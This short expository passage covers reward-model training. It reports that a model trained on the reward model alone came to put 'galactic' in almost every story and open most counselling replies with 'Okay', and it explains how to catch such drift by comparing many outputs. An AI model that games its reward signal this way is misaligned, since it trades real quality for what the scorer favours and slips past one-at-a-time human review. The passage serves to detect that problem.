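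Even careful human raters can miss a fault that appears only across many answers. By the end of Baldo and colleagues' training on the reward model alone, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay". A rater who sees one story at a time may find nothing wrong. Finding such faults requires reading many outputs side by side, or counting how often openings, words and themes recur before and after training.
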